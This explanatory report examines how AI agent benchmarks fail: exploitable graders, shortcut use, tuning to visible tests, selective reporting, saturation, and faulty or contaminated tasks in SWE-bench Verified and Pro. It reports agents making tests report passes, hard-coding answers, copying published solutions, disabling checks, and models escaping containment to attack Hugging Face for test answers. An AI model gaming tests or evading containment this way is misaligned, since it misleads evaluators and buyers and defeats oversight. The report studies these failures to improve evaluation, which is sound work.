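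3. **Exploit construction.** It writes an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, then improves it to pass as many tasks as possible. The attack can use only information and actions that a tested model would have.

The third stage matters because a suspicious line of code might be harmless. An attack that gets a high score without doing the tasks shows that the flaw is real.

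The team audited ten popular benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten, BenchJack's attacks got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs its tests in a container that the agent's changes can affect and accepts the results, so an agent could make every test report a pass. The exception was AgentBench, where the tasks are more varied and a single attack did not work on all of them.

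Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A designer could fix dozens of single-task flaws and hardly change the number of tasks an agent could exploit, because one flaw in a shared environment might expose them all. MLE-bench was also among the nine, although it had received full marks for outcome validity on Zhu and colleagues' checklist. Both results can be right because a grader can score honest work correctly and still be easy to exploit.

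### Repairing the flaws

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the flaws. After one round of repairs, the original attacks failed almost everywhere. But when BenchJack searched for new attacks, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, new attacks got around the repairs.

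The four benchmarks that improved differed from the others in their original design. They had features such as strong isolation between agent and grader, and graders that read results in a fixed format. Benchmarks that ran the agent and the grader in the same process need a redesign, because a patch could block one route to the grader but the agent could still reach it.

The team repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

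Zero here means that BenchJack could no longer find an attack. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for both attack and repair, so a weakness that Claude Code tends to miss could remain after every round. The measure also doesn't show whether the repairs hurt agents that do the task honestly. A grader that rejected everything would be impossible to exploit, so a designer should also run known correct solutions after each repair.

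### From a shortcut to a misleading score

A benchmark can be easy to exploit even if few agents exploit it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to trace what happened in actual runs. The paper uses *protocol* to mean a benchmark's whole setup, including the environment, the information the agent can get, the scoring and the checks on the score. A protocol is valid if an agent needs the intended ability to succeed.

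They look for three links, all of which have to be present: the protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the resulting score overstates the agent's ability. Suppose the refund agent opens a folder and sees the expected database. If it ignores the file and works out the refund itself, its pass is still good evidence of its ability. If it copies the file but the grader fails it anyway, the score is not inflated. A score can also overstate ability when the agent hasn't used a shortcut, as when a grader gives full marks to an empty submission.

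HackDetect analyzes the saved records of a finished run. It first establishes what the task was supposed to allow, then picks out events that might involve a shortcut. A language model checks which of the three links the records support for each event. It must cite the exact events, files and scores, and software rejects any citation that does not match the records. When the same task has scores with and without the shortcut, the difference measures the inflation.

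Shao and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, some of them internal to Tencent. Claude Opus 4.8 produced most of the runs. The audit found a supported problem in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% on AutoLab. The share was 21.7% or less everywhere else, and five sets of runs had no supported problems.

The audit of Frontier Science, a set of difficult science questions from OpenAI, covered only the 494 runs that passed, out of 960. It found problems in 331 of them, or about a third of all attempts, mostly because the agents had found the source paper online and copied its solution. For five other sets, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the team picked runs that already looked suspicious, so the problem rates are probably higher than they would be in a random sample.

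In a comparison with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs, the detector flagged 31 runs as copied and was right about 29. It missed nine of the 38 copied runs, so the audit may have undercounted copying.

What should count as a problem is debatable. One AutoLab task asks for an efficient way to sort numbers, and an agent got full marks by writing down the best published design. That would satisfy a company that wanted the design, and the score misleads only someone who takes it as evidence that the agent can discover such designs. Shao and colleagues accept that many of these actions are ordinary and break no rule, so they judge a run against the ability the benchmark claims to measure.

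When a shortcut did affect the score, it could add a lot: between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, in five cases with a usable comparison. On Frontier Science, access to the source paper added 0.447. In a task about inferring causes from data, the task generator listed causes before their effects, and using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. In the case with the 1.00 gain, an empty submission received full marks. The five cases show how large the inflation can be but not its typical size, because the team had built the causal task as a probe and two cases came from another benchmark's developers.

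SWE-bench Verified shows that agents may cheat far less often than a benchmark allows. BenchJack could pass nearly all of the benchmark's 500 tasks without solving any. Shao and colleagues found a problem in 23 of 106 runs selected as suspicious, and NIST's lower bounds for successful cheating were 0.1% for finding newer versions of the code and 0.2% for disabling checks. FrontierSWE was also almost completely exploitable, but only 4 of 42 runs had a problem, and those runs were not preselected. These low rates are some reassurance about past scores, but less about future ones, because a stronger agent may find shortcuts that its predecessors missed, and Rogero notes that successful cheating during training teaches a model to cheat more.

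### Tuning an agent to the test

Outsiders find it hard to see how a company tuned its agent. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an October experiment that used coding agents as the developers. Each coding agent received a written description of an agent that a customer wanted. In the tasks that started from scratch, it could test its work on two visible examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six hidden cases.

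Eleven of the agents built this way scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One had the answers to its two visible examples written into its code.

Tuning doesn't explain all of that drop. The hidden cases deliberately covered parts of the description that the examples left out, so an agent could fail them because it didn't handle those parts. Many of the agents also crashed or ran out of time. Of all the traced runs on hidden cases for these tasks, 58% failed a basic validity check, nearly always for one of those two reasons.

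In a second set of tasks, coding agents had to improve an existing agent's score on a known benchmark. This evidence is cleaner because the visible and hidden tasks came from the same pool. The improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible tasks but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of the gap is probably luck, because the researchers kept the version with the best visible score, and the best of several versions tends to have been lucky. But they also found code fitted to the visible tasks in 14 of the 25 runs. On the PinchBench benchmark, a coding agent added rules that recognised keywords and followed a prepared plan for each visible type of task. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible tasks and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

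A human team with months to work might tune more carefully, but it would still face the same temptation, and more visible examples may not remove it. In a smaller AgentSWE experiment on two tasks, providing two visible examples instead of none raised scores by about 30 points, but providing four did not raise them further.

### Publishing only the best run

Scores vary between runs, so a seller can raise its published score by running a test several times and reporting only the best result. The agent described earlier always passes 250 of the 500 refund tasks and has a 60% chance of passing each of the others, so it averages 80%. If the seller ran the whole test ten times and published only the best score, that score would average about 82.4%. With 50 tasks in the same proportions, it would average about 87%.

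The effect is larger when the seller can also choose among different versions of the agent. Wang, Qian and colleagues had the same coding agent build the same tutoring feature three times, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the hidden cases, an average of 52.2. Reporting only the best build would be accurate about that build but would badly mislead someone who planned to commission another.

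These figures show how much selective reporting could affect scores, but they don't measure how often companies do it. Companies usually keep discarded runs private, so readers can't tell from a published score whether it came from one run or twenty. Developers can also select a favorable result by choosing what to count. METR published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a developer could have reported only "over 270 hours" from the same data. The uneven comparisons in the September launch tables are a milder version of this problem.

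The simplest protection is for the developer to set the number of runs and the scoring rule in advance, then publish every result. An outside tester can enforce this more easily than a buyer can, because the tester has the logs.

### What the defences can and cannot do

**Separating the agent from the grader** prevents the most damaging attacks, which work on every task at once. The testing firm could copy the refund agent's final database to another machine and grade it there. But separation doesn't stop the agent from finding answers online, fix a weak scoring rule, or keep an engineer from tuning the agent to the tasks.

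Blocking internet access keeps agents from looking up some answers online, but a test that blocks everything may underestimate what an agent can do at work. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from CAISI, the NIST centre responsible for AI, describes how the centre moved its coding tests fully offline. Its cybersecurity tests still allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had legitimate uses for them.

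Barriers can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be contained got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to their tests. Rogero describes a more general pattern in which agents that are blocked from one route to an answer look for another. Evaluators therefore have to secure the surrounding systems as well as the grader.

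AgentSWE's results suggest that hidden tests are the best of these defences against tuning. They can also catch an agent that has hard-coded answers to the visible tests. But they work only while they stay hidden, and GPT-5.6 Sol got information about them through its trial submissions. Any score the agent receives during the task can reveal a little about the hidden tests. In one case that Shao and colleagues cite, feedback during the test inflated the score by 0.835. Limiting the number of submissions and giving less detailed feedback would help, but would also make the test less like work in which an agent can check its progress. Another drawback is that outsiders cannot examine hidden tasks for faults.

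Reviewing transcripts can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to block. People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so CAISI uses several models to flag suspicious ones and has people check those. The models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. Publishing the transcripts lets others search them again after someone discovers a new loophole.

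A reviewer cannot rely on asking the agent what it did, because in AISI's tests models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning doesn't always help either, since Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions. Reviews can also produce false alarms, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported a very high rate of them from its early methods. Because review happens after the runs, even a perfect one may leave the evaluator with too few honest runs to calculate a score, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

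Clear rules make the review easier. CAISI found that some of its old prompts failed to tell models that looking up answers was forbidden, while others banned reasonable research. It rewrote the prompts and reported fewer false alarms. But rules alone may not stop an agent from cheating. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero reproduces, adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate of reward hacking at 80%. The experiment used older models, so it doesn't show that current models ignore such instructions, but it is a reason to test whether they work.

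**Adversarial audits before release** can find a flaw before it affects any published score, without waiting for an agent to exploit it. BenchJack also makes these audits cheap enough to repeat. But an audit covers only the attacks that the auditor can find. It would not show that a developer had tuned its agent or discarded nineteen bad runs, and a new tool or scaffold can create a way to cheat that did not exist during the audit. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend another audit whenever the tasks, agents, scaffold or grader change. Under that advice, the testing firm would audit the refund test again when it gives agents a new tool for reading old orders.

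## How a benchmark stops telling the best agents apart

A benchmark with sound tasks, an accurate grader and no cheating can still be no help in choosing between the best agents. If every leading seller's agent scores between 79% and 81% on the refund test, the retailer can't tell from those scores which one to buy. Researchers call this *saturation*, and it often happens at scores well below 100%.

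### Why leaders tie below 100%

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. That maximum can be below 100%. For example, if a tenth of the tasks reject every correct solution, even a perfect agent scores only 90%, a limit called the *noise ceiling*.

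Akhtar and colleagues use the term *stagnation* for cases where the leaders are tied but still have room to improve. Four models were tied this way on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, with scores between 41% and 45% and margins of error of about 6 points. In June, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported a score of 65.5% for a new model, so the benchmark could again distinguish the leader from the rest. Stagnation is hard to recognise in advance because evaluators rarely know a benchmark's highest achievable score.

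*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software bugs, were tied at 79%, with 396 bugs fixed each. All of the top ten entries had fixed the same 285 bugs and none had fixed another 51, so only the remaining 164 could help to rank the ten.

On the tasks where two agents with adjacent ranks get different results, their wins mostly cancel out. In one typical pair, the agents had different results on 54 tasks, and one agent was ahead by two. The lead would have to be more than 14 tasks for a task-by-task comparison to separate them with 95% confidence. None of the 29 adjacent pairs in the top thirty passed a test of this kind.

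With more tasks of the same sort, the benchmark would need about 26,000, or 52 times as many as it has, to separate the two agents. If one agent came out ahead in 60% of the disagreements, instead of 28 out of 54, about 900 tasks would be enough. Liu and colleagues therefore advise designers to look for tasks that leading agents disagree on and that consistently favour one of them.

Removing the easy tasks doesn't help tell the best agents apart either. Rescoring the top thirty agents on only the 209 tasks that still distinguished the top twenty increased the spread of scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Agents ranked next to each other still couldn't be separated, because the removed tasks had never contributed to the comparison.

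Grading errors make small gaps between agents' scores even less reliable. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) used stricter tests that rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified. The rejection rate differed between agents by more than chance would explain, with a spread of about 2 points, while agents ranked next to each other typically score only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

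Correcting the marks reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. But deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, which suggests that the original order was mostly noise. The correction was more useful for broad comparisons, reducing the number of agents tied for the lead from 23 of the top 30 to 5.

### The 60-benchmark study

Akhtar and colleagues wanted to know which benchmarks saturate and why. In February 2026, they published a *saturation index* for 60 language-model benchmarks, calculated from the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of test items, n:

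SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE estimates the error in the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap divided by SE. The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and close to 0 when the gap is large enough to clearly tell the leaders apart.

The best score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 99.2%, and the fifth-best was 98.2%. The formula gives an SE of 0.034, or 3.4 points. Dividing the 0.01 gap between the two scores by the SE gives an R of about 0.30, which makes S 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues class an S of 0.9 or more as very high saturation.

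This result depends heavily on using √n. The ordinary standard error divides by n, which for MATH-500 would give an error of 0.7 points and an index of 0.14, a low level of saturation. The index uses √n because the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have dominated. With n instead, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them has saturated.

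With √n, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. Age and size were the most consistent predictors. About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age still mattered in a model that included all the properties. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same gap when n is larger.

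Private test sets did not seem to reduce saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence, and it doesn't contradict the case for hidden tests as a defence against tuning. Hiding the tasks can't stop the leading agents from all getting better at the work. Benchmarks with closed-ended answers, such as multiple choice, were about as saturated as those with open-ended answers. This finding is firmer because the two groups were similar in size and age.

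The sample contained only text benchmarks. Most were sets of questions, and a few tested agents, such as SWE-bench, τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. The study is therefore better evidence about how to define saturation than about what causes it in agent tests. The index also doesn't account for differences between scaffolds or between runs of the same agent, which matter more for agents than for models answering questions.

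Agent benchmarks may well saturate sooner because they tend to be small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports an agent that passed 83 of them. If a rival passed the same 83 in a single run, it would also have to pass all six remaining tasks for an exact test to distinguish the two agents with 95% confidence.

Saturation also depends on which agents are being compared. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) measured saturation by the gap between the best and the median model, and excluded only four of its 56 benchmarks as saturated. The two studies used different benchmarks, but their results probably also differ partly because it's easier to tell a leader from an average model than from four other leaders. A retailer deciding between an expensive new agent and a cheap old one may still learn a lot from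 a benchmark that can't rank the newest five.

### What pass/fail scoring throws away

Scoring discards some of the differences between agents that the tests measure. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query but records only whether the time is below the threshold for passing. Of the benchmark's 89 tasks, 18 reduce a measurement to pass or fail in this way.

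Dong, Zhan and Hu reran 13 of those tasks with four models and kept the measurements. Three of the models tied on passes and failures. On a task about optimising a financial portfolio, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting program, while the other two models' median solutions were 1.3 times as fast. Each model ran each task only three times, so the results are better evidence of differences on particular tasks than of an overall ranking.

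A benchmark can also stop telling the best agents apart when its pass mark is a human result. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a better solution is always possible. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers, or groups of models that the benchmark can't tell apart. When Dong, Zhan and Hu instead counted a pass for matching the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten became a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten that contestant, but they got no credit for how much better they did. Giving credit for exceeding the human result separated the top ten, but giving partial credit for falling short of it did not.

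They therefore propose a graded score. It requires two fixed points, or *anchors*, for each task: a baseline result, J_base, and a strong reference result, J_ref, such as an expert's. If the agent's result is J, its score is:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the work passes a strict check that it is correct and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert has cut this to 20, a fourfold speedup. Several agents then try the same task:

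| Agent's program | Speedup | Pass/fail against the expert | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives wrong answers | Any | Fail | 0 |
| 40 seconds | 2 times | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 times | Pass | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 8 times | Pass | 1.5 |
| 1 second | 80 times | Pass | 3 |

The logarithm gives the same credit for each doubling of speed. Without the limit of 3, a task where the expert barely improved on the baseline could dominate the average. In one set of speed tasks, the expert's program for one task was only 1.001 times as fast as the original, and that task would have made up a third of the total score without a limit.

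Designers freeze and date the anchors so that a later version of the benchmark can use the same scale. Because computers get faster, the evaluator reruns the baseline and reference programs on the machine that tests the agents. To test a shared scale, Dong, Zhan and Hu divided ALE-Bench into an "old" half and a harder "new" half. Rerunning just three agents let them link the two halves almost as accurately as rerunning every old model.

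They report cost separately. Among the tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, a difference a buyer would want to know about. But when they combined quality and cost into one number for ALE-Bench, the result mostly ranked the models from cheapest to most expensive.

The graded score doesn't always separate agents better than pass/fail scoring. It helped most on ALE-Bench, where pass/fail scoring had stopped working. On MLE-bench, where pass/fail scoring still separated the leaders, the graded score produced three tiers instead of four. Agents can also game a measured quantity, and two runs in the Terminal-Bench experiment passed by reward hacking.

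Many jobs also have no suitable quantity to measure. Dong, Zhan and Hu found none in the 20 tasks they examined from τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test. A refund is either right or wrong, so a test of refund agents would gain more from a stricter grader and a separate record of costs.

### How quickly scores have risen

The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

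When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5. Those scores amount to about six, five and four projects out of 240, so the benchmark could not rank the three agents. This is a *floor effect*, a tie at the bottom of the scale.

By mid-2026 the best score was Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released in early September. Fable 5.2 was now clearly ahead, but the benchmark still couldn't separate the next two models, Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, whose scores differed by about one project.

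Better models explain only part of the increase. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety also used stronger scaffolds, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

The newer models also exposed a problem with automated grading. The Center had adjusted a model judge until it agreed with human reviewers about earlier agents, which succeeded on about 3% of projects. The same judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human reviewers scored it at 6.3%. One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of from its crude 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. A grader that is accurate for today's agents may therefore need to be checked again when better agents arrive.

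Some tests have gone from useful to saturated in a single model generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous leading model in this area had scored 78.5%.

### How hard a new test should be

If a benchmark may last only a year, its designers have a reason to start with very difficult tasks. El Filali and Bedar report that Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, considers a benchmark already obsolete if the best model scores 80% at launch. They suggest aiming for a score between 0.1% and 10%. Press also recommends imagining tasks so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero.

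In *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, Konwinski (2024) argued that such benchmarks direct research towards skills that models don't yet have. His example was SWE-bench, where the top score was then 12.5%.

Such a test is much less useful to someone choosing an agent now. In October 2025, an architecture firm could reasonably have concluded from the Remote Labor Index that agents weren't ready to take over whole projects. But it couldn't have learned which agent would be most useful for smaller jobs, such as checking the measurements on a floor plan. The retailer has the same problem if a refund test contains only bizarre disputes that every agent gets wrong, because it needs to know how the agents handle ordinary returns.

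Dong, Zhan and Hu show a similar trade-off on a fixed set of tasks. When they raised ALE-Bench's pass mark from the median human to the contest winner, the newer top ten separated into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task. Moving the pass mark made the benchmark useful for a different group of models without widening the range it could measure. They did not test the effect of also adding new tasks, as a new version usually would.

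The way designers make a test hard can also exaggerate later progress. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 considers a designer who tries a model on many tasks and keeps only the 30% it fails. That model then scores 0% when the benchmark launches. If the failures were just bad luck, another model of the same ability would be expected to score 70%. Real failures are partly due to difficulty, so the jump would normally be smaller, but some of it would still not reflect greater ability. Designers can reduce the problem by running the model several times before they reject a task, and by working out what makes the remaining tasks harder.

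Someone building a private test has less reason to worry about how long it lasts. The programmer ezyang (2025) adds only tasks that a leading model fails but that a model ought to manage. He doesn't mind if his test saturates, because that means the models have become better at his work.

Another approach is to keep the tasks realistic while leaving more room for scores to rise. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends longer projects, work that is harder to grade, and problems on which an agent can keep improving after it beats the best human. These tests take more time and money to build. For most public benchmarks, a wide range of difficulty is probably better than near-zero scores at launch, because ordinary tasks help today's buyers and the hardest ones leave room for later agents to improve. The designer should report results for each difficulty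 level separately, since a single average would hide the differences between them.

### What a saturated test is still good for

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when a valid benchmark saturates, the leading models may have mastered the task. The retailer could then use the refund test as a minimum requirement. If most serious agents score about 96%, it can reject one that scores 80% and choose among the rest on price, speed and security.

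*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gives an example from web programming. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, so the success rate was no basis for choosing between them, but Fable 5.1 was cheaper.

A saturated test can still be used for *non-regression testing*, which means checking that a change hasn't made a system worse. El Filali and Bedar distinguish this from ranking. The retailer could rerun the refund test whenever the seller updates the model or scaffold. A fall from 96% to 88% on 500 tasks would be a clear warning, even though the test could no longer show which of the leading agents was best.

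An agent that meets the minimum score may still be unsafe to use. One that scores 96% still fails one task in 25, and if all the leading agents fail the same kind of refund, switching to another leading agent won't fix it. The retailer should look at the failed tasks before deciding which refunds to leave to its clerks.

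## SWE-bench and its two successors, 2023 to 2026

When a leading agent keeps failing a task, the task may be hard or it may be faulty. OpenAI investigated such failures twice in 2026, on the two best-known tests of coding agents. Both times it found so many faulty tasks that it withdrew its support for the test. It had recommended the second test as a replacement for the first.

### Real bugs, graded by the original tests

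SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a bug report or feature request on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. The evaluator restores the project to its state before the fix and gives the agent the code and the report or request. The agent must write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

The programmers who fixed the original problem usually wrote tests along with the fix, and SWE-bench uses those tests to grade the agent, which doesn't see them. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must pass after the agent's patch. The rest passed before and must still pass, which shows that the agent hasn't broken something else.

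This is an easy way to get thousands of realistic tasks, but the programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning package, a user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The test required a warning whose exact wording the developers had chosen in a later discussion that the agent could not read.

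OpenAI was using SWE-bench to judge how dangerous its models might become, so it wanted to remove bad tasks that could make the models look less capable than they were. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question, or noted another major problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

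GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI warned even then that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the tasks.

### The audit of Verified in February 2026

Eighteen months later, progress had slowed. The best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures. It picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives these results, with the task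 counts worked out from its percentages:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on a detail that the description leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task of the first kind, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In one task of the second kind, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three fixes even though the description covers only one of the bugs.

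The 82 faulty tasks make up 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI examined, but 16.4% of the full set of 500. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the larger figure to the whole benchmark, reporting that at least 59.4% of its tasks were flawed, which would be 297 tasks. But OpenAI had chosen the 138 tasks because a strong model often failed them, and a common reason for such failures is a test that rejects correct work, so the rate can't be extended to all 500. On the other 362 tasks, o3 regularly produced patches that passed the tests.

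The true rate for the whole set may not be 16.4% either, because the audit left out those 362 tasks. The audit would have missed most tests that are too weak, since models pass the tasks with weak tests and those tasks never look suspicious.

If all 82 faulty tasks rejected every honest solution, a perfect agent would pass 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was only about 14 tasks below that noise ceiling. But an agent sometimes passes a faulty task anyway. If f is the share of tasks with faults of this kind, and g is the chance that a perfect agent passes one of them, then:

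noise ceiling = 1 − f(1 − g)

With f at 0.164, lucky passes raise the ceiling from 83.6% when g is 0 to 88.5% when g is 0.3. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible, and it suspected that the model had seen the answers.

### How answers get into training data

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because developers collect public code and text in bulk to train their models. The bug reports, fixes and tests behind SWE-bench are all on GitHub. Release notes describe the fixes, later versions of each package contain them, and researchers post the benchmark itself online.

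A model can benefit from what it learned about a project in training without having memorised the fix. The hidden tests for one task from Django, a package for building websites, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had perhaps arrived around version 4.1. It had learned enough about Django's history to work out what the tests would require.

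To look for memorised fixes, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the fix and the tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to elicit details from each model. Another model rated how much new information the answers contained. For the strongest cases, a further check looked at whether GPT-5's questions had revealed too much.

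OpenAI found strong cases for all three models, but its published example for Claude is less convincing than the one for Gemini. Given little more than a task's identification number, Gemini produced the description and the fix, down to the line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them. Claude quoted several lines of code and a comment word for word, but they came from the old code that the fix deleted, which an agent taking the test can read anyway. The question had also already said what the fix was for.

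A probe like this can establish that a model has seen particular tasks, but not how much contamination raised its score, because a model that remembers a fix might have solved the task anyway. OpenAI found evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen, but it didn't publish the size of that effect or the number of tasks each model recalled. A negative result is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a task, since a different question might have drawn out the answer. A model that knows about `edit_only` has an advantage even if it can't recite the patch.

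Researchers can also compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks in which models did better on the tasks most similar to their training data, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are easier, so this method can't measure contamination precisely either.

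OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Until better tests existed, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement

Scale AI, a company that also sells evaluation services to AI laboratories, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three parts. Most published scores are based on the 731 public tasks. Scale AI keeps another 858 private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from startups, and only the scores on them are public.

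For the public part, Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. It expected companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. But the code is still on the open internet, so the licences protect it only if companies respect them.

The tasks are also larger, with an average fix of 107 lines across four files. To avoid cases like `get_annotation`, Scale AI added written requirements and the names that the tests required. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

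OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Others were also moving to Pro, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that CAIS would track the benchmark on its public dashboard. CAIS had already noticed that agents could find fixes in a project's stored history or on GitHub, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy of the benchmark.

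### The audit of Pro in July 2026

OpenAI audited Pro's public tasks next. An automated filter went through the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at all 731 tasks and flagged 286 for closer study. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
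| Five software engineers reviewed each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* summarizes this as about 30% and ends with "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro." Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages apply to the whole public set. They could be too low, because nobody examined the 445 tasks that passed the filter more closely.

Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. OpenAI also found tests too weak to catch incomplete work. This was the main fault in 9.4% of Pro's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

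OpenAI noted that the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure exaggerates the gain. It matches a result that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at medium effort with a $2 spending limit, but the best score in their main table was already 43.6%.

### What other auditors found

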